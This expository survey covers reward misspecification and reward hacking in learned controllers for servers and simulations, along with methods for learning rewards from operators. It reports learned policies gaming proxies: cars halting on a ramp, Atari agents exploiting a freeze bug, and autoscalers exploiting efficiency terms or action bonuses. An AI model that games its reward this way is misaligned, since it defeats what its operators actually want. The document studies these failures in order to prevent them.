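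A proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it gives one a higher score but the operator prefers the other. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal scores when the operator prefers one, but it never reverses the operator's preference.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot and three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is still unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the reward while lowering the value to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave things out as long as the omissions together matter less than any single thing the reward includes. A web-service reward that covers response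 time but omits cost, churn and data safety would fail that test for most operators.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return can't train anything, so the only useful safe proxy is in effect the true reward on a different scale.

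The reason is that a controller can mix policies. Suppose an autoscaler has three, with invented values:

| Policy | Worth to the operator | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| One replica at all times | 0 | 0 |
| Four replicas at all times | 6 | 3 |
| Replicas follow the traffic | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss between the worst and the best | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the three original policies correctly. But the controller could also toss a coin at the start and run either the worst policy or the best one. The operator values the steady policy of four replicas at 6 and the coin toss at 5, but the proxy scores them at 3 and 5, which reverses their order. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy would have to score the steady policy at exactly 6, the same fraction of the way from worst to best as in the operator's values. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy has to match the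 true reward everywhere.

Most learned controllers randomise at each step rather than once at the start. The proof for them is harder, but it also uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits a given state and takes a given action there.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when only policies that come close to the best proxy score are considered, and when only policies that are almost deterministic are considered. An operator therefore can't avoid the theorem by ignoring bad policies on the grounds that training is unlikely to end in one.

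Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies helps. For any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of two policies on the list. The proxy in the table is an example if the controller can run only the first three policies. An operator who lets a learner pick one of four fixed settings is therefore better placed than one who trains a neural network to output probabilities. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the operator's proxy may not be safe.

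The definition is also very strict, since one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. Their theorem gives operators a good reason not to trust a proxy without limiting the policies or the amount of optimisation, but operators can't use it to predict whether a particular reward will cause trouble.

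### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A reward with a wrong weight includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with a wrong concept measures something else instead of the goal. A reward with a wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

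Five of the nine rewards produced controllers that scored worse on the true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error, and the counts may understate the harm from wrong weights. Pan and colleagues list the wrong weight in the Atari game as harmless, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward there.

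All three errors are easy to make when managing servers. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

A wrong weight may have no effect until the error passes a threshold. Suppose traffic is steady, four replicas always meet the SLO, and three or fewer always miss it. The reward subtracts 0.01 per replica at each step, and it should subtract 1 for a violation to match the operator's actual loss. With those weights, four replicas score −0.04 per step and one replica scores −1.01. If the operator sets the violation penalty to 0.05 by mistake, four replicas still score best, at −0.04 against −0.06 for one, so an error by a factor of 20 does no harm. If the operator sets it to 0.02, one replica scores best, at −0.03, and the service misses its SLO at every step.

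The controller that refuses requests is an example of a wrong concept, because its reward uses response time as a proxy for good service. Suppose one server can handle 120 requests a second and 115 arrive. The table uses the standard model of a single queue with random arrival and service times. The last column counts the requests answered within 200 ms.

| Admitted per second | Refused per second | Average response time | Answered in time, per second |
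|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0 | 200 ms | 73 |
| 105 | 10 | 67 ms | **100** |
| 100 | 15 | 50 ms | 98 |
| 50 | 65 | 14 ms | 50 |
| 10 | 105 | 9 ms | 10 |

A controller rewarded for low average response time ends up refusing almost all requests. Forbidding refusals would also be a mistake, because turning away ten requests a second raises the number of people who get a timely answer from 73 to 100. A better reward is the share of all arriving requests that get a timely answer, which treats a refusal the same as a slow answer. The controller then earns the most reward by refusing about ten requests a second.

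A reward for tuning a database can have the wrong scope. Many databases can either write each transaction to disk before confirming it, or confirm it immediately and write to disk once a second. Writing once a second is faster, but a crash can then destroy up to a second of confirmed transactions. Suppose a program tunes the database of a shop that takes 50 orders a second, and its reward is the throughput in a ten-minute test. If the machine crashes once a year, the chance of a crash during any one test is about 1 in 50,000, so the reward will almost certainly reflect the extra throughput but not the possible loss of up to 50 orders. A shop might accept that risk if it knew about it, though a bank probably wouldn't. A tuner with this reward would favour the faster setting for both, without anyone having considered the risk.

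Pan and colleagues' best-known result came from a reward that measured the wrong concept. In their traffic simulation, a learned policy controlled a few self-driving cars merging onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The operator wanted a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the on-ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck there.

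When the networks reached a certain size, the proxy score suddenly jumped and the true score collapsed. Pan and colleagues found similar jumps in four of the nine cases. The true score also fell when the cars could adjust their acceleration in finer steps, while the proxy score stayed about the same. These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks by today's standards, but they still suggest that a reward that has worked for years may fail when an operator replaces the controller with a more capable one.

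### Staying close to a controller that works

Average speed was a sensible proxy as long as cars behaved like ordinary cars. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, which for an autoscaler could be the threshold rule already in use. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward ($r > 0$) over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

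This definition is closer to an operator's concerns than one that compares every possible pair of policies. By this standard, a learned autoscaler that performs worse than it could but still beats the old rule isn't hacking its reward. The definition also explains the refusals. Fast pages and satisfied visitors go together under a controller that never refuses anyone, but optimisation takes the service into situations the old controller never produced, where the two are no longer correlated.

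Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad this can get. Let $g$ be the new policy's improvement over the base policy by the proxy, and $G$ its improvement by the true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour would be for the base policy. To calculate it, we divide how often the new policy does each thing by how often the base policy does it, average these ratios over everything the new policy does, and subtract one.

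Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 1.25$, the true reward has improved by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations. If the new policy does anything the base policy never did, such as refusing a request, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on three of the simulations Pan and colleagues had used. The table shows the true return (higher is better). The first two rows are in thousands.

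| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.7 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three cases. In the epidemic case, though, it recovered only a small part of the possible gain, because discouraging unfamiliar behaviour also discourages good strategies that the base policy never used.

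The penalty has to apply to the situations a policy leads to as well as the actions it chooses. A common alternative penalises only changes in the actions chosen in each state, but this failed to beat the base policy in the insulin simulation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost unchanged by that measure, yet over many doses the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. An autoscaler that removes a little spare capacity at every step could gradually run short in the same way.

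Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst case. Many different true rewards could have a correlation of $r$ with the same proxy. Their method assumes that the true reward is whichever of these is least favourable to the current policy, and looks for the policy that does best under that assumption. In the notation above, it maximises

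$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This expression is a lower bound on the true improvement. It gives 0.50 and −0.24 for the two examples, instead of 0.41 and −0.25. The guarantee is therefore slightly stronger when the policy stays close to familiar behaviour, and barely changes when it doesn't.

Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how unfamiliar a policy's behaviour is. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier implementation trained this network too little, so the resulting policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer reduced those visits and made the older method more robust too.

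The new method had better worst-case returns than the old one in the tests, as expected, since it trains for them. The traffic and epidemic simulations provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 plausible sets of weights for the true reward at each level of correlation, and the new method's returns across these sets were higher on average and varied less.

An operator using either method would have to supply $r$, but can't measure the correlation with a reward that nobody has written down. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$, and point out that the earlier work chose its penalty by checking the true reward, which is impossible in practice. They searched for values of $r$ themselves and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the simulation. Neither group tested its method on a computer system, although servers suit the approach in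 one respect, because most operators already have a base policy and months of logs from it.

### An efficiency target that the controller sets itself

Two autoscalers published in 2026 have rewards with visible loopholes. One is the controller in *Learning to Remember*, which sets the CPU target of a Kubernetes autoscaler and receives a quarter of its reward for keeping actual CPU use close to that target. The efficiency score is 1 if use is within ten percentage points of the target, and otherwise

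$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\text{actual} - \text{target}}{50}\right)^2\right)$$

The controller can choose a target of 30, 50, 70 or 90%. In the tests, its replicas used about 16% of their requested CPU on average. At that level, the choice of target alone makes a large difference to the score:

| Target | Efficiency score | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
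| 70% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

A low target also makes Kubernetes run more replicas, which keeps CPU use low and close to the target. The reward's designers included the efficiency term to prevent chronic overprovisioning, but a controller can satisfy it while overprovisioning, as long as it sets a low target.

The trained controller did choose 30% in most steps, in every training run and on both clusters. The designers consider this good provisioning, arguing that the low target keeps capacity in place throughout a burst of traffic, so short lulls don't trigger a premature reduction. They chose a moving target because they expected a fixed one to make the controller and the Kubernetes autoscaler work against each other.

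One of their own comparisons makes the efficiency term look worse. When they cut the trained controller's memory from eight observations to one, it switched to a 90% target and ran about 7 replicas instead of 24 under the same traffic pattern, at 56% CPU use. Average response time rose from about 21 ms to 28 ms, and the mean reward fell from 0.75 to 0.59. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about half of that fall comes from the efficiency term, which gave the one-observation version a lower score even though it handled the work with less than a third of the replicas.

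That isn't proof of reward hacking, because a controller might choose the 30% target for speed alone. The version with more replicas was faster, and response time has more than twice the weight of efficiency. That version also used far fewer replicas than KEDA, which averaged 47. Researchers could settle the matter by training the same controller with a target that the operator sets and checking whether it still runs as many replicas.

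The same controller has a second action, which multiplies the traffic entering the service by 1, 2 or 3. The multiplier can't go below 1, so the controller can't improve response times by refusing requests, but it can raise its efficiency score by creating work. If CPU use is 10% and the target is 30%, doubling the traffic raises use to about 20% and the score from 0.85 to 1. This is possible only in a test that replays recorded traffic, because a live service can't admit requests that nobody sent. When the researchers fixed the multiplier at 1, the mean reward on one cluster was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.71 when the controller could choose. Response times were also slower in that run, so the lower reward doesn't show that the controller had been creating work to score better.

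### A bonus for doing something

The other reward belongs to SAIR, the autoscaler for chains of machine-learning services by Su and colleagues. Every 30 seconds, a language model reads the current metrics and a selection of past decisions with their rewards, and then chooses the next change. The reward includes a bonus for acting during a violation:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.3 \times \left(\frac{\text{p99}}{\text{target}} - 1\right) \times \text{size of the action}$$

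The bonus is zero when the service meets its target. Leaving aside adjustments to processors and memory, the size of an action is the number of replicas it adds or removes, counted equally, plus half the number of stages it changes.

Suppose a slow database outside SAIR's control has raised p99 to 300 ms against a target of 200 ms, so nothing SAIR does will change response times in the next 30 seconds. The penalty for the violation is −1.25 whichever action SAIR takes.

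| Action | Size | Bonus | Bonus plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Add one replica to one stage | 1.5 | 0.23 | −1.03 |
| Remove one replica from each of three stages | 4.5 | 0.68 | −0.58 |
| Add two replicas to each of three stages | 7.5 | 1.13 | −0.13 |

Among useless changes, the reward is highest for the largest, and it is higher for removing replicas from an overloaded service than for leaving the service alone. The cost term barely matters here, because with the budget of $100 an hour in SAIR's instructions, spending another $10 an hour lowers the reward by 0.03.

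The way SAIR learns could make this worse. It saves only decisions with a positive total reward and shows them to the language model as good examples. Another part of the reward is always positive and can exceed 1 for a favourable combination of response time and cost. This part could make the total reward positive for the removal shown in the table, and SAIR would then save a reduction in capacity during an overload as a good example.

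SAIR's reward creates no incentive to prolong a violation, because SAIR scores each decision separately and bases the penalty on the response time after the action. An action that ends the violation earns the same bonus as one that doesn't, and it avoids the penalty. A controller that maximised a long-run total, by contrast, could lose nothing by keeping the response time just above the target and collecting bonuses. At 20% over the target, the largest change in the table earns a bonus of 0.45 against a penalty of 0.44.

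Su and colleagues added the bonus to encourage changes to several stages at once. In a chain of services, fixing one bottleneck often moves the queue to the next stage, and SAIR correctly identified bottlenecks that involved several stages only about 70% of the time. The bonus seems to have worked, since without it p99 response time in their text-generation test was 11.4% higher and throughput was 2.7% lower. However, the test had only three runs, and results varied by up to 8% between them.

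They report no abuse of the bonus, and several things make abuse harder. A separate program limits each change to two replicas per stage and enforces a wait of 60 seconds between additions and 120 seconds between removals. The language model's instructions include a warning that cutting resources by more than half is dangerous. A language model has also learned from its training text that removing servers during an overload is a bad idea, whereas a network trained from scratch on this reward would have to learn that from the penalties. Counting only additions towards the size of an action would remove the worst part of the loophole, but the bonus would still reward adding replicas that don't help.

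### Cases that people have observed

The lost orders, refused requests and rewarded removals are hypothetical. There are also observed cases, some from controllers for computer systems.

Su and colleagues trained their own versions of two older learned autoscalers, FIRM and AWARE, in a simulator. On the text-generation service, both versions cut SLA violations from roughly 40% with an untrained network to about 21%, but they also kept more capacity than an idle service needed. Neither reward includes a cost term, so training did not penalise spare capacity. Omitting the term is an extreme case of a wrong weight, since it gives a goal that matters a weight of zero.

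The scheduler Decima postponed large jobs until the end of a training episode because its reward didn't cover what happened after the episode.

A controller can also exploit a mistake in the simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' Atari controllers, which were rewarded for surviving without shooting, found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level while the game kept counting. A simulated data centre with a comparable bug, such as replicas that start instantly or refused requests that are missing from the statistics, would reward controllers that depend on it. Systems like HELIOS, which choose control programs by their simulated scores, face the same risk. The winning program could owe its score to the bug and lose that advantage on a live system.

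For FIRM and AWARE, moving to a live system had the opposite effect. Su and colleagues installed the trained policies on real servers, where the policies' rewards should have led them to waste capacity. FIRM never scaled. AWARE changed its capacity only occasionally, and its p99 response time during bursts reached 556 ms against a target of 200 ms. This happened because what the policies had learned in a simplified model of queues didn't carry over to the real servers, not because of the flaw in the reward.

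### When the reward is right and the learning fails

The replica benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a clearer example of a controller behaving badly under a reasonable reward. The learning algorithm DDPG settled on a single replica in all five training runs, regardless of traffic. It had the lowest bill of any controller and some of the worst service. From this behaviour alone, someone might conclude that the reward put too much weight on saving money.

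The reward in fact punishes the behaviour heavily. It charges 0.01 for each replica and 1 for each violation. On constant traffic a single replica was nearly enough. But when traffic rose steadily, the threshold rule avoided every violation with about three replicas on average, which scores −0.03 per step. One replica scores −1.01 at every step in violation. This wasn't an overload like the one in which Unity's arbiter abandoned its trading site, because the service could meet its target at a modest price. By the written reward, DDPG's policy was far worse than a simple rule. (The published violation counts reach 989 in a test of 240 steps, so they can't be numbers of steps, but they still show which controllers did worse.)

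Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the algorithm and the task. DDPG produces a number between −1 and 1, and the benchmark converts it into one of five changes to the replica count. Any output between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, means no change. DDPG learns by adjusting its output slightly in the direction that improves the reward, but adjustments within a range have no effect, and the reward changes abruptly at the edge of a range. They add that 50,000 training steps may have been too few.

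The results for TD3, an algorithm closely related to DDPG that had the same problem with its outputs, support the view that learning failed. Its published averages are consistent with three runs that got stuck at one replica and two that got stuck at or near the maximum of ten. A reward that overvalued thrift might explain the runs with one replica, but not the runs with ten. The mismatch can't fully explain the failure, however, because SAC, a third algorithm with continuous outputs, had the fewest violations of all on bursty traffic.

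An operator can often tell a training failure from a wrong reward by scoring the trained controller and a simple rule with the written reward. If the rule scores higher, as it did against DDPG when traffic rose, training has failed to find a policy that scores as well as the rule. If the trained controller scores higher and the operator still prefers the rule, the reward is wrong. Longer training or a better algorithm might help DDPG, but either can make the effects of a wrong reward worse. In the traffic simulation, it was a more capable network that blocked the on-ramp.

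## Can the goal be learned from operators instead of written by them?

Walsh and colleagues built Unity around utility functions, but they conceded in their 2004 paper that people will often find it hard to express what they value in a large, complex system. They called for better interfaces and for preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking questions. Other researchers have tried to infer the goal by watching operators work.

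### Deciding with half-known utilities

An arbiter that divides servers among applications can often choose well without having every application's complete utility function. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) describes an arbiter that has each application's utility at a few allocations. It assumes only that extra resources never lower the utility, so the known values give an upper and a lower bound on the utility at allocations between them.

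Suppose applications A and B share three servers. A is worth 20 with one server and 100 with three, and B is worth 30 with one and 60 with three. Both are worth 0 with none. Their values with two servers haven't been worked out, but A's lies between 20 and 100, and B's between 30 and 60.

The maximum regret of a division $a$ is the most the operator could lose by choosing it:

$$MR(a) = \max_{u \in U}\, \max_{a'} \left[ V(a', u) - V(a, u) \right]$$

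Here $V(a, u)$ is the total value of division $a$ if the true utilities are $u$, $U$ contains all the utilities that fit the answers so far, and $a'$ is any possible division. The minimax-regret rule picks the division whose maximum regret is smallest.

| Servers for A / B | Total value | Worst case for this choice | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 100 | 2 / 1 would have given 130 | **30** |
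| 2 / 1 | 50 to 130 | It gives 50, and 3 / 0 would have given 100 | 50 |
| 1 / 2 | 50 to 80 | It gives 50, and 2 / 1 would have given 130 | 80 |
| 0 / 3 | 60 | 2 / 1 would have given 130 | 70 |

The arbiter therefore gives all three servers to A and risks losing at most 30.

Asking one more question, whether two servers are worth at least 70 to A, removes that risk. If they are, the 2 / 1 division is worth at least 100, and no other division is worth more than 100. If they aren't, 2 / 1 is worth less than 100, so 3 / 0 is best. Either way, the regret falls from 30 to zero, and nobody has to find the exact value. Asking what two servers are worth to B would not have helped, because the 1 / 2 division can't be worth more than 80.

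Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when they are unknown. An operator with good probability estimates would usually do better to maximise expected value, since minimax regret gives full weight to a worst case that may be very unlikely.

### How many questions does it take?

In the 2003 experiments, three or four applications shared a divisible resource. Each application had two classes of customer, whose contracts paid well for response times below a threshold and almost nothing above it. The arbiter began with each application's utility for none of the resource, all of it, and two random amounts in between. After that, it compared its current best division with the alternative that would cause the most regret, and queried each application about the part of its utility curve that one of those two divisions depended on.

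In the sample runs that Boutilier and colleagues plot, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, and much faster than with random questions or questions spread evenly over the curve. The plots cover up to 50 questions per application, a tiny fraction of the 10,000 allocation levels the arbiter could ask about. Regret fell more slowly with four applications than with three. In a follow-up, *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing* (2005), Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues reported a much faster way to compute regret and new questioning strategies that found near-optimal allocations from very little utility information.

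Service targets make an application's utility jump from zero to its maximum at one exact allocation. If the resource is infinitely divisible, the jump can lie between any two allocations the arbiter has asked about. Boutilier and colleagues prove that for some such utilities no finite number of questions brings the regret below half the largest application's full value. But servers usually come in whole units, so the arbiter can check every allocation where the jump could be.

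In these experiments, programs answered the questions. Each program had a contract and a performance model, and could calculate an exact answer given enough computing time. Long computing times were a problem in 2003, and the method shortened them, but it didn't help with the problem Walsh and colleagues had raised about people.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) adapts the idea to a human user, who may have "neither the ability nor the patience" to supply a full utility function. The user is mainly asked for bounds, through questions called standard gambles. An operator might have to choose between 300 ms pages for certain on a sale day and a coin toss between 100 ms pages and a complete outage. If the outage counts as 0 and the fast pages as 1, an operator who prefers the certain option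 values 300 ms pages at 0.5 or more. Asking about the parts of the utility function that affect the current best choice worked much better than repeatedly halving the largest remaining uncertainty.

Splitting the utility function into a sum of small parts also reduces the number of values to ask the operator about. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but if the utility is a sum of five parts that each depend on two features, there are only 20 values to find. The split has to match the operator's preferences, though. If slow pages matter more during a sale, "slow" and "sale" must belong to the same part, and the person designing the questions has to know that beforehand.

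### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to produce behaviour. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual simplification for large systems, which is to assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of given features. The algorithm then only has to find the weights.

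A reward learned from an operator's actions can, if it is right, rank the options in situations the operator never faced. Copying the actions directly is simpler but gives little guidance in those situations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of learning a reward from behaviour in 2000, also argued that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's total reward exceeds that of every alternative policy by a margin.

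*Auto-Scaling with Apprenticeship Learning* (Hakimzadeh, Nicholson and Lugones, 2018), a one-page proposal, applies a related method to autoscaling. Apprenticeship learning infers a reward mainly to match an expert's behaviour. *Defining Problem from Solutions* (2024), a survey of inverse reinforcement learning in networking, lists uses in allocating transmission power and in sending tasks to nearby servers. In the task-sending case, the "expert" is an exact search algorithm, so there is no human preference to discover.

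### VMware's design

The most detailed plan for learning a reward from the people who run a system is a patent application from VMware, a company that makes software for running virtual machines. Nag, Yankov and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Reinforcement-learning-based Application Manager That Learns And Improves A Reward Function*, describe a controller that works alongside human operators. It repeats the following steps:

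1. If an operator has submitted an action, the controller carries it out. Otherwise it proposes an action from its own policy and starts a timer.
2. If an operator accepts the proposal, or the timer runs out, the controller goes ahead. If an operator rejects it, the controller does nothing for that step. If an operator makes a counterproposal, the controller carries that out instead.
3. The controller adds the state, the action and the resulting state to a record called a trajectory. From time to time it files the trajectory in a database and starts a new one.
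4. Each rejection or counterproposal adds a fixed amount to a running count. When the count passes a threshold, the controller learns a new reward from the stored trajectories, resets the count and empties the database.

When the system is first installed, it has no reward, or one that is always zero. The operators do much of the managing themselves until there are enough trajectories to learn from.

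The reward is a weighted sum of functions of the system's state:

$$R(s) = \theta_1 g_1(s) + \theta_2 g_2(s) + \dots + \theta_m g_m(s)$$

In the simplest version, each $g_i$ is one metric, such as response time or the hourly cost of rented machines. The reward is then linear in every metric, so it can't express a target such as a 200 ms response time. Because the learning finds only the weights, the designer still has to choose the shape of each $g_i$ beforehand, including any threshold.

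To find the weights, the controller takes a recorded trajectory $J$ and generates $z$ synthetic ones, $J_1$ to $J_z$, each by following a random policy. (Few operators would allow random policies on a live service, so this step presumably needs a simulator.) It then looks for weights that score the recorded trajectory above the synthetic ones by as much as possible. In simplified form, it solves

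$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{j=1}^{z} p\big(V_\theta(J) - V_\theta(J_j)\big)$$

where $V_\theta$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The function $p$ gives extra weight to negative differences, which discourages weights that score any synthetic trajectory above the operator's. The controller repeats this for each recorded trajectory and combines the results with its earlier weights, for example by averaging.

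The application describes a design and reports no measurements of how well it works, but it specifies enough of the method to test on paper.

### Sixty-fold uncertainty from three runs

Suppose the database holds one run by an operator, and the controller generates two random runs to compare with it. Each run lasts 100 steps. A replica-step is one replica running for one step.

| Run | SLO violations | Replica-steps |
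|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 500 |
| Random policy 1 | 40 | 300 |
| Random policy 2 | 1 | 800 |

Let $v$ be the penalty for one violation, measured in replica-steps. The operator's run beats the first random run if $2v + 500 < 40v + 300$, or $v$ above about 5.3. It beats the second if $2v + 500 < v + 800$, or $v$ below 300. Any penalty between about 5.3 and 300 therefore makes the operator's run the best of the three.

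The rule of maximising the difference picks one end of this range, and the units determine which end. Doubling all the weights would double every difference, so suppose they must add up to 1. If the cost metric counts replicas, the operator's combined lead over the two random runs is $37\theta_1 + 100\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ is the weight on violations and $\theta_2$ the weight on cost. The rule then makes the cost weight as large as it can while still ranking the operator's run first, which gives a price of 5.3. If the metric counts replicas in tens, the combined lead is $37\theta_1 + 10\theta_2$. The rule then makes the violation weight as large as it can instead, which gives a price of 300 for the same operator behaviour.

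Random policies are also poor comparisons because most of them manage a service so badly that almost any sensible reward ranks the operator above them. A policy that differs from the operator's by one replica at busy times would narrow the range of possible rewards much more.

The width of the penalty range makes no difference on an ordinary day. If four replicas always meet the SLO and fewer always miss it, a controller with a violation penalty of either 5.3 or 300 keeps four running. Now suppose a sale requires ten. Running ten replicas incurs a penalty of 10 per step, while running one incurs 1 plus the violation penalty. If that penalty is 5.3, the total for one replica is 6.3, so the controller runs one and misses the SLO. If it is 300, the controller runs all ten. The operator can't tell from the ordinary days in the database which of these controllers the learning has produced.

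More data from the same conditions wouldn't solve this. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that different rewards can lead to exactly the same choices, so even unlimited observations generally can't identify the right one. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The potential-based hints described earlier are another example, since nobody can tell from an optimal operator's behaviour whether the reward includes them.

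Statisticians get a unique reward function by adding a restriction, such as setting the reward for one reference action to zero in every state. An autoscaler's designer could use "leave the number of replicas unchanged" as the reference action. But that action is fine when traffic is light and terrible during an overload, so the resulting reward function would not be the operator's.

Watching the operator under different conditions is more promising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough across the observed environments, the learned reward carries over to new ones, even though parts of it remain undetermined. For a web service, that means recording how operators handle sales, hardware failures and overloads as well as ordinary traffic. Such events are rare, and operators are most likely to make mistakes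 during them.

Asking the operator is quicker. The range from 5.3 to 300 spans a factor of 57. If the operator says whether a violation is worse than 40 replica-steps, that shrinks to a factor of about 7.5, and two more well-chosen questions reduce it to 1.7. Three yes-or-no answers may therefore narrow the range more than months of logs would, as long as the operator can answer them reliably.

A learning algorithm can also keep track of its own uncertainty. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it as the operator acts:

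$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The result is a range of plausible rewards. A controller could act on its own when the same action is best under nearly all of them, and ask the operator when the best action differs, as it would before the sale. It can't do this if the designer keeps only the most probable reward. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries* keeps only that one, but it studies attackers, who wouldn't answer such questions.

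### Mistakes, habits and silence

Real operators are not the perfect experts assumed so far. They misread graphs, forget to remove spare capacity after a busy weekend and copy whatever worked last time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the objection that margin methods treat even a flawed demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. If the operator left twenty replicas running by mistake, a margin method looks for weights that favor twenty replicas.

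Some algorithms allow for errors by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that such work generally assumes a person's behaviour stays fixed over time, and studies people who are still learning. This matters for VMware's design, which learns its first reward after installation, during a period the patent application describes as "presumably attentive supervision". If the managed software is also new, the operators may be paying close attention but have little idea yet how it behaves.

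Habits can be harder to correct than mistakes because they may be rational for the person who has them. An on-call engineer who is woken up by outages but never sees the cloud bill will probably keep more spare capacity than the company would choose. A reward learned from the engineer's actions would accurately reproduce this preference and so be wrong for the company.

The most serious flaw in the VMware design is that it counts silence as approval. If the timer runs out before an operator responds, the controller stores "an acceptance indication", just as it does when an operator clicks accept. Going ahead without an answer is practical, because a service can't wait all night for someone to approve a new replica, but the controller could do so without recording an approval.

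If the controller makes a proposal every 15 seconds, it makes 5,760 a day. Even if diligent operators answer 60 of them, the other 5,700, or 99%, count as accepted. Only rejections and counterproposals count toward triggering relearning, so a team that stops looking at the screen never triggers it, however badly the controller behaves.

Operators' silence also affects what the controller learns, because the stored trajectories include steps that nobody reviewed, and the learning procedure treats them as examples of good management. If operators object often enough to trigger relearning, the database will by then consist mostly of the controller's own actions under the reward they are objecting to. The procedure looks for weights that rank this behaviour above random behaviour, and the existing weights probably do that already.

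Rejections do little to correct the learned goal. When an operator rejects a proposal to add two replicas because the service needs four, the controller does nothing for that step, and the trajectory records doing nothing as the example to imitate. The rejection counts towards the trigger, but the fitting procedure that Nag and colleagues describe in detail doesn't use the fact that the operator turned down that particular action.

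These problems are fixable. A designer could label time-outs separately and exclude unreviewed steps from learning. A rejection could count as a comparison in which the operator preferred doing nothing to the proposed action. A counterproposal is more informative because it names an action the operator considers better than the controller's. Methods for learning from such comparisons already exist.

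### Learning from comparisons

The standard method shows a person two outcomes and asks which is better. It then fits a reward using the Bradley–Terry model, which *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) applies to people's rankings of a robot's behaviour. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of two outcomes, the probability that the person prefers B is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

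If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the model predicts that the person picks B 73% of the time. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward to make the collected answers as probable as possible. Because the model allows for some picks of the lower-scoring option, a single mistaken answer has a limited effect on the reward.

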